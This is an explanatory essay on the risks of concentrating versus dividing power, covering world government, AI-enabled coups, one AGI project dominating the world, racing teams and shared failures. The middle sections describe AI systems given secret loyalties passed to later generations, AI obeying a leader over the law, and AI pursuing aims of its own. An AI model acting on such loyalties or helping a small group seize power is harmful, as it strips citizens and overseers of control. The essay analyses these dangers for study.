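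A world state would escape this dilemma. It could stagnate safely because its future leaders would have no foreign country to admire and no rival to fall behind. Stagnation might even help the regime, since banning all change is easier than working out which changes are harmless. In Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, a short summary of the chapter, Caplan names two great dangers: technology that solves the problem of succession, and political movement towards world government.

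A simple calculation shows why these two dangers are worse together. Suppose a regime has a fixed chance each year of falling to causes inside it, such as a reforming successor, and another fixed chance of falling to outside pressure. Its expected life is then roughly

1 ÷ (yearly chance from inside + yearly chance from outside).

| | Inside chance of 2% a year | Inside chance of 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
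| Outside chance of 3% a year | 20 years | 32 years |
| No outside pressure | 50 years | 1,000 years |

The percentages are invented, and in reality the two kinds of pressure overlap, because foreign examples work partly by changing insiders' minds. But the pattern holds for any similar numbers. A regime that only removed outside pressure, or only solved succession, would still fall within a lifetime or so, while one that did both could last for many centuries.

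Caplan has very little evidence. He counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one observation, because each country's fall affected the others. With so few cases, nobody can tell how much of the reform came from foreign examples and how much from a tyrant's death. Stalin and Mao would have died in a world state too. Caplan also notes that ordinary authoritarian governments, which want obedience but don't try to remake their subjects, have often lasted a long time beside freer neighbours. A world dictatorship of that kind might be less murderous than Stalin's and harder to end.

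### Replacing the people who can refuse

Rulers have also always depended on people inside their own territory. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can leak files or deliberately lose them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this limit by letting a small group seize power using an automated workforce instead of human supporters.

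Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, takes the argument further in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Anyone who wants to do something on that scale must now persuade many people that it is good, or at least acceptable. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she says that coups and invasions also require this persuasion, and that the requirement keeps the most abhorrent projects from succeeding.

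Suppose a coup needs 20 officers, and each is 80 per cent likely to go along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 go along is about 1 per cent. If 20 copies of one AI system do the officers' jobs instead, they will probably all obey or all refuse, because they have the same training, and the plotter's chance rises to about 80 per cent. Real officers watch one another and often join whichever side seems to be winning, so the 1 per cent estimate is too low, but a plotter who needs the consent of many people still has many chances to fail.

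The same uniformity could protect a constitution. If developers had trained the system to refuse illegal orders, and the training had worked, every copy would refuse. A great deal therefore depends on who decides what the systems are loyal to. *Extreme power concentration* describes three ways this could go wrong:

- A head of state could have military AI trained to obey the leader personally instead of the law.
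- The head of an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty, which each generation of systems would pass on to the next as it helped to build it. Governments might then buy these systems without knowing.
- An attacker with a large lead in hacking could take over many military systems at once.

A plotter might not need a large force. In several past coups, a few battalions took power by persuading the rest of the army to stay out. But there have been almost no coups in mature democracies, and armed forces may be slow to hand weapons to machines they can't check. Auditors may learn to detect secret loyalties in AI systems. Plotters might also hesitate to rely on an AI that could turn on them.

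AI could weaken ordinary people even without a coup, by making their work unnecessary. A government that relies on income tax has a selfish reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated, and workers can strike. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that the rich and powerful have depended on other people's labour throughout history, and would have much less reason to support public education or welfare payments if machines replaced that labour.

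Carvalho also argues that a leading AI company's market power reaches across borders, because people anywhere can use AI over the internet. The company could punish a whole country by cutting off a service its businesses relied on. This is the chokepoint effect again, but it affects a large part of the world's thinking instead of its bank transfers. Carvalho adds that the danger from dominant companies depends on how easily rivals can catch up, but that workers lose bargaining power either way.

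Hadshar thinks wealth and control of information may matter as much as force. Elections might continue while AI systems run by large companies help choose the candidates and a handful of people decide foreign policy and investment out of public view. She accepts that this would be far more extreme than anything in the past, and says she wouldn't worry about it if AI stayed at its present level. Most people could lose their influence this way without any single ruler gaining it.

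### From one AI project to a world government

A coup captures one country, but Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how a single AI project might come to govern every country. That project would be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. If these systems can do AI research, they may build better systems, which then build even better ones. This feedback loop, called an intelligence explosion, could quickly lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

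The path depends on a series of assumptions, and each could fail.

| Assumption | What could make it fail |
|---|---|
| Developers can make AI do what they intend | The AI pursues aims of its own |
| AGI leads quickly to superintelligence | Slow experiments or shortages hold up research |
| Rapid progress lasts long enough to create a huge lead | Progress levels off and followers catch up |
| The project can advance mostly by itself | It needs chips or other supplies that outsiders control |
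| Nobody stops the project in time | A government seizes it, or foreign states threaten it |
| Those in charge keep their power | They publish the AI or hand it to elected leaders |

If the first assumption holds, somebody has to decide whom the AI obeys. Forethought thinks the most obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would then control the AI and any later systems it built. If the others hold too, the board could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world completely. Forethought speculates that the board might, for example, automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other states without bloodshed and sabotage anyone else's attempt to build superintelligence.

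The whole path is much less likely than any one of its six assumptions. If each assumption were 70 per cent likely once the earlier ones held, the chance of all six holding would be only about 12 per cent. Worldwide power could also arise by other routes, such as a treaty or a war, so a low probability for this path wouldn't show that worldwide power is unlikely.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI will produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total thinking done by AI grows more than 500 times as fast. The computing power used for the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year, and better methods cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third each year. Once AI contributes as much to research as people do, its growth would account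 for most of the growth in total research effort.

The main objection is that bottlenecks would slow progress, and the paper accepts part of it. Progress would be fastest in fields such as mathematics and computer science, where researchers can work by reasoning and simulation. It would be slower in drug development and particle physics, where experiments take a long time or are expensive. Military power may also depend on slow steps, such as building the factories needed to produce an army.

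Rivals could also be close behind. Suppose the second project is six months behind the first. If technology advances at ten times its usual speed, that lead is worth five years of ordinary progress, which might be enough to make the second country's weapons useless. But if the second project goes through its own intelligence explosion, it will reach the same point six months later, and the gap will close once progress slows. The leader would therefore have to use its advantage within months or find a way to hold the follower back.

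Forethought considers a private company the least likely candidate to govern the world, because the company's own government has far more force. Officials can watch the company's work and take the company over when it becomes too powerful. A takeover would prevent the company from ruling, but it would give the company's AI to the government. Other countries could then threaten war, or refuse to supply chipmaking equipment, unless the leading state shared its systems. These threats would be less effective against a coalition of governments that controlled the whole chip supply chain.

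The prospect of world government could be dangerous even if none ever formed. Countries outside the leading project might steal its AI, attack its computers or neglect safety to catch up. Forethought thinks that sharing the benefits widely and credibly promising to respect other countries' sovereignty would reduce this danger. But such a promise would be hard to believe if the project was about to become strong enough to break it without penalty.

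### Could a world regime still decay from within?

George Orwell, whom Caplan quotes, listed four ways a ruling group can fall: conquest from outside, a revolt by badly governed masses, the rise of a strong and discontented middle group, and a loss of confidence in itself. A world government would face only the last three, because there would be no outside power to conquer it.

Large states have often broken up from within. China's dynasties, for example, kept collapsing even though they had few equals nearby. But many of those collapses also involved invaders, so there is no clear historical example of an empire that faced no outsiders.

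Fear also keeps totalitarian rulers ignorant of coming disasters, because reporting one is close to dissent. Caplan cites Stalin, who ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Caplan concludes that totalitarian governments are less likely to foresee disasters, though they can be good at dealing with those they take seriously, because they can force people and resources into the task. Stalin developed nuclear weapons quickly this way. A world government that missed the first signs of a pandemic would have no foreign doctors to warn it.

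AI might remove some of these weaknesses. *Extreme power concentration* points out that strikes and uprisings would have no force if machines did all the economic and military work. Dictators die, but a government run by AI could preserve their values for ever, a solution to the succession problem that Caplan feared. AI could also report bad news that human officials might withhold for fear of prison, but a ruler who punishes unwelcome advice might prefer a machine trained to flatter.

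Bostrom says only that a singleton might be stable forever, if surveillance and mind control became good enough to stop any internal challenge. He adds that other technologies, such as more widely used cryptography, could make it harder for a centralised singleton to form.

### When is concentrated power a catastrophe?

Even a permanent world regime might not be cruel. *Extreme power concentration* considers several reasons for hope but does not find them compelling. AI might create so much wealth that the rulers could make everyone rich at little cost to themselves. Autocrats repress people partly to protect their position, so rulers certain of keeping power would have less reason to. A single authority would also end the risk of war between great powers, and could keep dangerous technology away from terrorists.

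These hopes depend on the character of a few people. Someone willing to seize power over everyone may well have other bad traits, and a well-meaning ruler could later change course without penalty. Kind rulers could also make their own moral errors permanent. If the Romans had gained permanent worldwide power, they might have kept slavery forever, and no society without slaves would have existed to show that slavery was unnecessary.

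*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets a useful standard for proving that people have permanently lost control to AI. One must show that they have handed it important decisions, that they no longer have meaningful influence, and that they have no realistic way to regain that influence. The last condition would not hold under a world government with free elections and armed forces loyal to the law, because voters could still replace the government. The condition would come much closer to holding if the soldiers and officials were machines that obeyed a single family.

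### How likely do experts think it is?

Few people have tried to quantify these dangers. The largest recent attempt, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings with reasons, read one another's reasons and may then revise their ratings. The experts considered 24 AI risks over the five years to 2030, first assuming that governments and companies took no further precautions and then assuming that they took practical, affordable ones.

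| | No further precautions | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |

The figures are the average chance that experts gave to catastrophic harm. For power centralisation without further precautions, the 95 per cent confidence interval is 12.1 to 24.8 per cent. Its average severity was 3.47 on a scale of 1 to 5, close to the highest score of 3.49. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5 per cent included power centralisation, and only weapons and cyberattacks were chosen more often.

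Saeri and colleagues defined the risk behind the 18 per cent figure to include unfair distribution of AI's benefits and growing inequality, so the figure is not an estimate of the chance of a world government. They counted harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy. A loss of $100 billion is about $12 for each person on Earth, so an expert could expect a catastrophe by this definition without expecting anyone to lose the right to vote. The researchers also warn that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

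Caplan personally put the chance at 5 per cent that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. The law professor Ilya Somin, also giving a personal judgement, wrote on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy that even if a world government existed, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be far less than 50 per cent.

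In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan also warned that exaggerated fears about the end of the world might become an excuse for world government, and that unification could be a greater threat than the dangers it was meant to prevent. Whether it would be a greater threat depends on how dangerous a divided world would be.

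## What hazards come from dividing power among many actors?

Dividing power limits the harm that one bad ruler can do, but it also lets more actors make a disastrous mistake. When technology had a shorter reach, a careless laboratory or an aggressive state mostly harmed its neighbours. If each of a hundred actors can affect the whole world, any one of them could harm everybody. Rivalry adds to the danger, because actors that fear losing may take risks that none of them would take without rivals.

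### How the risk grows with the number of actors

Suppose *n* actors each have a probability *p* of causing a worldwide catastrophe in a given period, and no actor's behaviour affects the others'. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each actor independently has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance that five actors all avoid one is 0.99^5, or 95.1 per cent, which leaves a 4.9 per cent chance of disaster. With 100 actors, the chance of disaster is 63 per cent. The risk also accumulates over time. If each actor's risk is 1 per cent a year, the chance of disaster reaches 63 per cent after 20 years with five actors, and after a century with one.

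The formula overstates the risk if the same events make everyone dangerous at once. Suppose no actor would cause a catastrophe in nine periods out of ten, but in the tenth a world crisis gives each actor a 10 per cent chance of causing one. Each actor's average chance per period is still 1 per cent, but the chance that at least one of 100 actors causes a catastrophe in a given period falls to about 10 per cent, because the risk exists only during crises.

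For a given average risk per actor, disaster is more likely when some actors are riskier than others. If 100 actors each independently have a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent. If two of them have a 50 per cent chance each and the other 98 have none, the average is still 1 per cent, but the chance of disaster is 75 per cent. Halving the number of actors would cut the chance to about 40 per cent in the first case, but shutting down 50 of the careful actors in the second would not reduce it.

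Merging all the actors into one helps only if the remaining actor is careful. A single power with a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe is about twice as dangerous as five with a 1 per cent chance each, and its chance of causing one, *p*, may well rise once no rival is left to restrain it. The formula also assumes that a catastrophe anywhere reaches everyone, so it overstates the risk to everyone if people can contain the damage.

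### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The number of dangerous actors could become enormous if a new technology let ordinary people destroy cities. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

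Nuclear weapons turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that a battery, some metal and some glass were enough to build one. Szilard couldn't have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have made the same discovery. Governments could have closed physics departments and confiscated glass, but some people would have hidden theirs. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who were merely curious would have destroyed many cities.

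Nick Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and states can't be relied on to cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves. By devastation, Bostrom means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

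Even very rare motives matter in a large enough population. If one person in ten million would destroy a city given the chance, the world has about 800 such people. If only 1,000 people have the means, the chance that any of them has the motive is about 1 in 10,000. If everyone has the means, attacks are practically certain.

The damage each attack does also matters. Bostrom thinks that most cities might survive if a team of five needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb. If the same effort could produce a disease that killed billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

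Other vulnerabilities arise from ordinary incentives. If states could track missile submarines, striking first could give a state an advantage, which might tempt even cautious leaders to start a nuclear war. If global warming were much worse, millions of people could ruin the world by each doing slight damage.

However, some accidents could happen even in a united world. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium wouldn't contribute to the explosion. A world government's scientists could have made the same mistake.

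Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. It is hard to test, because a world that hasn't yet discovered a technology that would destroy it looks the same as a world where no such technology is possible. His general remedy for weapons that anyone could make includes constant surveillance of the whole world, which could also help a singleton stay in power forever. He suggests narrower measures for particular dangers, such as having a few closely watched companies make DNA to order so that laboratories don't need their own machines. A vulnerability can also end if somebody invents an affordable defence.

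### What can small groups do with AI?

AI may let small groups attempt cyberattacks that used to require a skilled team. The UK AI Security Institute tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on one of these networks, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

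A real attack would be harder in some ways. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders or defensive software, and models are not penalized for setting off alerts. The security company Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. According to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on 39 per cent of the challenges rated hard, compared with 17 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

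A company that runs its own model can refuse suspicious requests and close accounts. It loses this control if it releases the model's weights, because anyone can then download them. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in cyber tests, and the gap was smaller in later tests. AISI warns that these results don't predict whether open models will match the most recent advances.

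The evidence from biology is more reassuring. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. AI did help with computer-based tasks, raising novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). Laboratory work also requires manual skill, which may explain the difference. But models have improved since mid-2025, and a trial of average novices provides little evidence about how much AI could help an unusually able person.

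### Why well-meaning actors also cause harm

Dividing power among many actors can lead to catastrophe even if none of them intends it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers actors who all want what is best for everyone, and who can each go ahead with a project alone. If they judge the project independently, the most optimistic of them decides for all. Harmful projects therefore go ahead too often, which the paper calls the unilateralist's curse. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, did so in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

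Suppose a project would do harm, with a true value of −1. Each actor's estimate of that value has a random error, which follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. An actor goes ahead if its estimate is above zero, which happens 16 per cent of the time.

| Number of actors | Chance that at least one goes ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 20 | 97% |

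The last row fits one of their imagined cases, in which any of the 20 most technologically advanced countries could cool the planet by releasing particles into the air.

Voting greatly reduces the problem. If five actors agree to follow the majority, the harmful project goes ahead only when at least three overestimate its value, and the chance of this happening falls from 58 to 3 per cent. Actors who can't communicate can each demand stronger evidence instead. If good and bad projects are equally common, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that two actors should each go ahead only when their estimate of the project's value exceeds 0.54, and that four actors should each do so only when it exceeds 1.

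Biologists have shown that voluntary restraint can work. In 1974, a large group of American researchers agreed to pause work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines.

Giving everyone a veto would create the opposite problem, because any one actor could block a good project by mistake. If a project's true value is +1 and each of five actors can block it, at least one will wrongly do so 58 per cent of the time. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council can each veto most resolutions, although they also use the veto to protect their own interests.

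The model's assumption of independent errors often fails. Scientists who have all read the same flawed study will tend to overestimate the same project. When errors are shared in this way, extra actors add less risk, but a vote among them also gives less protection.

Acting alone has sometimes done good as well. *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues admit history doesn't clearly support their principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought this was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember such successes better than the failures. They also suggest that scholars used to be too deferential, so a little recklessness may have helped, whereas science now rewards originality.

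### Do rivals cut safety to win?

Actors who know that a step is dangerous may still take it if they expect a rival to take it first. Before the first atomic test, Manhattan Project scientists calculated that an explosion couldn't set fire to the atmosphere. Bostrom asks what they would have done if they had instead found a 1 per cent chance that it would, and had needed another ten years to settle the question. They might have gone ahead for fear of a German bomb.

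*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When *μ* is high, capability matters more than safety level in determining who wins. The teams' enmity, *e*, is 0 if they don't mind who wins and 1 if a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

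Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε* ÷ *μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, so the cut also costs it *ε* ÷ *n* in extra risk of disaster. The gain and the cost balance when

*s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*).

If this comes to 1 or more, every team takes full precautions. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

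| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Full enmity (*e* = 1), *μ* = 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Half enmity (*e* = 0.5), *μ* = 1 | 0% | 60% |
| Full enmity (*e* = 1), *μ* = 2 | 0% | 60% |

Knowing more about rivals can make the race more dangerous. With two fully hostile teams and *μ* at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent if both teams' capabilities are public, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. This complicates efforts to build trust between rivals through openness.

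Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, less capable teams cut safety most, and such a team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. With enmity at 0.5 and *μ* at 5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and about 1.3 per cent with five.

In the model, safety only slows a team down. In practice, rivals can also compete on safety, since customers may avoid a company whose products seem dangerous. If we add this to the model and lost customers cancel four-fifths of the advantage from cutting safety, five fully hostile teams with *μ* at 1 all take full precautions, and the chance of disaster falls from 80 per cent to zero.

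Competition for customers encourages precautions most when they protect the customers themselves. Car buyers will pay for good brakes, but they have less reason to pay for a cleaner exhaust, which mostly protects other people. Precautions against a worldwide catastrophe mostly protect other people too. Customers also can't reward precautions they can't see, and a team that expects to dominate the world after winning may not care about keeping its customers.

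### Does longer reach favour attack?

Longer reach could also make war more likely by making attack easier. Scholars call the relative ease of attack and defence the offence-defence balance. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, defines it as the difference between what a state can expect from attacking and from defending. He distinguishes it from the balance of power, because a state with better tanks than its enemy may win whether it attacks or defends.

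Distance helps defenders, as in Boulding's model, so longer reach removes one of their advantages. But attackers gain an advantage of their own only if something else, such as surprise, rewards striking first. According to Blagden's *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (2021), scholars have generally held that weapons' mobility helps attackers and their firepower helps defenders, though critics reject this division.

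In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024), Bressler, Trager and Dafoe model two identical states that choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. They find that as attack becomes easier, the states' welfare first falls and then rises, whereas many scholars have argued that it only falls. The states do best when defence is much stronger, because a small army is then enough to deter an invasion. As attack becomes easier, each state has to spend more on deterrence, until deterrence fails and they fight.

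In Bressler and colleagues' model, states do worst when neither attack nor defence has the advantage. An extra weapon then makes the most difference to who wins, so both states arm heavily. If attack then gains the advantage, war remains likely, but the states spend less on it and it ends sooner. A war in the model is a series of operations that continues until one is decisive. Each operation has a 1 ÷ (*m* + 1) chance of stalemate, where *m* is the advantage of attack over defence.

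| Balance | Chance of stalemate | Expected number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Defence favoured 10 to 1 (*m* = 0.1) | 91% | 11 |
| Neither favoured (*m* = 1) | 50% | 2 |
| Attack favoured 10 to 1 (*m* = 10) | 9% | 1.1 |

A war would last longest when defence is strongest, but states then have little reason to start one.

Napoleon's campaigns illustrate the difference. He invaded Prussia with 160,000 men and took Berlin in 19 days. Russia's size and poor farmland made it much harder to attack, so he spent months assembling 685,000 men. Most of them died, deserted or were captured.

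If longer reach only removes the defender's advantage, it could move states from the best part of the U to the worst. A strong advantage for attack is better than that in this model, largely because one state conquers the other and no longer needs an army to deter it. Qin, for example, took only nine years to conquer its rivals and end China's Warring States period in 221 BC. But the loser in the model gets nothing, so the two states are better off only on average, before they know which of them will win.

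Bressler and colleagues acknowledge that conquest could make a bad regime harder to remove. They also deny that their result supports uniting the whole world, because oceans and mountains still help defenders, and nuclear weapons can leave even a certain winner worse off than if it had not fought. Leaders also often misjudge the balance of power. Germany in 1941 and Iraq in 1980 expected quick victories but fought for years.

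European history gives some evidence that strong attack can discourage war. Fearon finds that wars between 1648 and 1789 were frequent and long, with few decisive battles, while those between 1815 and 1914 were rarer and usually shorter. He infers that attack was stronger in the later period, and suggests that rulers became more cautious because they could now lose their throne in a defeat instead of a border province. But neighbouring states have been much more likely to fight than distant ones, which fits the usual view that easier attack causes war. Fearon's estimate of the strength of attack is also based on the wars that took place, which may not be typical of those that leaders avoided.

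The balance can also shift as both sides invest more. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) finds that in simple models of invasions and cyberattacks, extra investment favours attack at first and defence later. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker can use only those that it finds and the defender misses. If each side finds a random 10 per cent, the attacker has 9 usable flaws on average. If each finds half, it has 25, and if each finds 90 per cent, it has 9 again. Better tools for both sides could therefore make software less safe before making it safer.

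### Losing influence without a ruler

Competition could also take power from people without giving it to anyone in particular. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people largely because they need people to take part. In the United States, labour receives about 60 per cent of national output, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. If AI replaced most workers, people would lose much of the income that lets them influence what firms produce.

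Competition could shift most of a market's decisions to AI even if no firm wants that result. Suppose firms with a tenth of a market hand most of their decisions to AI, and their sales then grow 10 per cent a year relative to those of firms that keep people in charge. They will have about 55 per cent of the market after 25 years and 93 per cent after 50, even if no other firm changes its policy. Governments face similar pressure if AI strengthens a rival's army or economy.

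Kulveit and colleagues compare the danger to that of states that live on oil revenue. Such a state depends less on taxing its people, who then take less part in politics, and it can use the revenue to keep the army and the elite loyal. The comparison doesn't prove that democracy would fail. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one despite large oil revenues. Many countries would likewise have elections in place before AI took over most of the work.

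Kulveit and colleagues argue that if voters taxed the profits from AI and shared the money, citizens would depend on the state at a time when the state needed them less. Companies could also use their growing wealth to lobby against the taxes. A government given the power to protect people from manipulative AI could use that power to control what they read.

People might lose influence while their lives seemed to be improving. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people grow richer but have less and less say over what the economy does. In the worst one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities. Because rising output could hide the early stages, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking, for example, the share of major company decisions that AI makes.

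The argument depends on AI eventually doing almost all work better or more cheaply than people, including supervising other AI. If some essential jobs still needed people, the people doing them could refuse to work and so keep some bargaining power.

A world authority could reduce the competitive pressure by making every firm keep people in charge of important decisions. Separate governments could agree on the same rule, if each could check that the others were enforcing it. But a world authority wouldn't restore people's bargaining power, because it wouldn't need their labour any more than rival states would.

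## When does diversification prevent a shared failure?

Diversification prevents a shared failure only if the units don't depend on the same thing and a failure in one unit doesn't spread to the others. Longer reach makes both conditions harder to meet, because it lets one supplier serve the whole world and lets diseases, attacks and faulty software travel further.

### The effect of one shared cause

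Suppose *n* units do the same job, and each has an independent chance *p* of failing in a given period. The chance that all of them fail is *p*^*n*. For five units that each fail 10 per cent of the time, this is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000.

If there is also a 1 per cent chance of a single event that would disable every unit at once, the chance that all five fail rises to about 1 per cent, a thousand times higher than before.

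| Number of units | Chance that all fail independently | Chance with a 1% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% |

Adding more units after the third makes almost no difference, and making each unit more reliable doesn't help much either. If each of the five units failed only 1 per cent of the time, the total risk would still be about 1 per cent, whereas halving the chance of the shared event would halve the total risk.

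Shared causes of failure are easy to overlook because they are rare. If a shared cause has a 1 per cent chance of occurring each year, there is a 60 per cent chance that it will not occur in fifty years. During those years, the operators would see single units fail many times and could easily conclude that the units always fail separately.

### How much spread cancels the benefit of division?

Containment means keeping a failure within the place where it began. Let *s* be the share of failures that escape and bring down everyone. The chance of a global failure is then about

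1 − (1 − *p* × *s*)^*n*,

compared with *p* for a single undivided unit. The table uses five regions that each have a 10 per cent chance of failing by themselves.

| Share of failures that spread | Chance that every region fails | Chance that any given region fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001% | 10% |
| 10% | 4.9% | 13.5% |
| 21% | 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 23% | 27% |
| All | 41% | 41% |

An undivided world would have a 10 per cent chance of failing everywhere. Division lowers that risk only if fewer than about 21 per cent of failures spread. This limit falls to about 5 per cent with 20 regions and about 1 per cent with 100, so a world with more regions needs better barriers between them.

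The last column shows that division has a drawback even when it works. If a tenth of failures spread, the chance of losing everything falls by half, but each region becomes more likely to fail because its neighbours' failures can now reach it too. Division is still worthwhile if losing everyone at once is much worse than losing one region on five separate occasions. That is plausible, since survivors can send help and rebuild.

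These figures are only an illustration. They are based on the assumptions that regions fail independently, that a failure either stays within one region or spreads to all of them, and that an undivided world is as likely to fail as one small region. A large government might be less likely to fail because it can afford better inspectors, or more likely because it is too complicated for anyone to inspect.

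Longer reach raises *s*. When a sea voyage took six weeks, an infectious disease often ran its course on board, but an aircraft can deliver an infected passenger before symptoms appear. Rauch and Bar-Yam's simulated predators died out everywhere once enough long-distance links let them escape each local collapse. Faster communication can lower *s* by getting warnings out sooner, but a warning that would have overtaken a ship may arrive too late to stop a computer worm.

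### Diversified banks can form an undiversified system

Banks diversify by spreading their money over many investments, but if every bank does this, they may all end up holding the same things. Suppose there are two banks and two investments, houses and farms. Each year, each investment has an 8 per cent chance of a mild crash and a 2 per cent chance of a severe one. Any crash in houses ruins a bank that owns only houses. A bank with half its money in each investment survives a mild crash in one of them, but is ruined by mild crashes in both or a severe crash in either.

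| | One bank holds houses, the other farms | Both banks hold half of each |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given bank fails | 10% | 4.6% |
| Chance that both fail | 1% | 4.6% |

Each bank becomes safer by diversifying, but the two now always fail together. This is an improvement for the country only if a double failure costs less than five times as much as a single one. It could easily cost more, because no surviving bank is left to take over the failed banks' customers. A regulator might therefore want banks to differ, even if that makes each one riskier.

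Banks have little reason of their own to stay different from one another. VoxEU's *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system* explains that a bank ignores the risk it creates for others when it becomes more like them. Managers also have a personal reason to copy their rivals, because they are unlikely to lose their jobs over losses that everyone else made too.

### A faulty update and 8.5 million crashes

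On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. The Stack reports that Microsoft put the number of affected devices at 8.5 million, and that the crashes grounded flights, stopped cancer operations and froze cash machines. Emergency call centres also lost service for several hours, according to Communications of the ACM. The cause was a software error, not an attack. CrowdStrike's program expected 20 inputs and the update supplied 21, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

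The hospitals, airlines and banks had different owners and did different work, but they had all installed the same program. The failure didn't spread from one to another, so using different programs would have helped, while barriers between them would not. Computers running other operating systems kept working because the update was only for Windows.

The update spread quickly, which made the damage worse. It was available for only 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, but most customers had set the software to update automatically. Recovery was much slower, with about 99 per cent of CrowdStrike's Windows installations back online by 29 July, ten days later, according to the company's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024).

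If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to one computer in a hundred and waited for reports, about 85,000 devices might have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But the update was meant to detect a new method of attack, so computers that received it later would have stayed exposed for longer.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Farmers who all plant one variety of a crop can lose everything to one disease. By analogy, researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Most early warnings about it concerned rare shocks, but Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing an algorithm can do harm even without such a shock.

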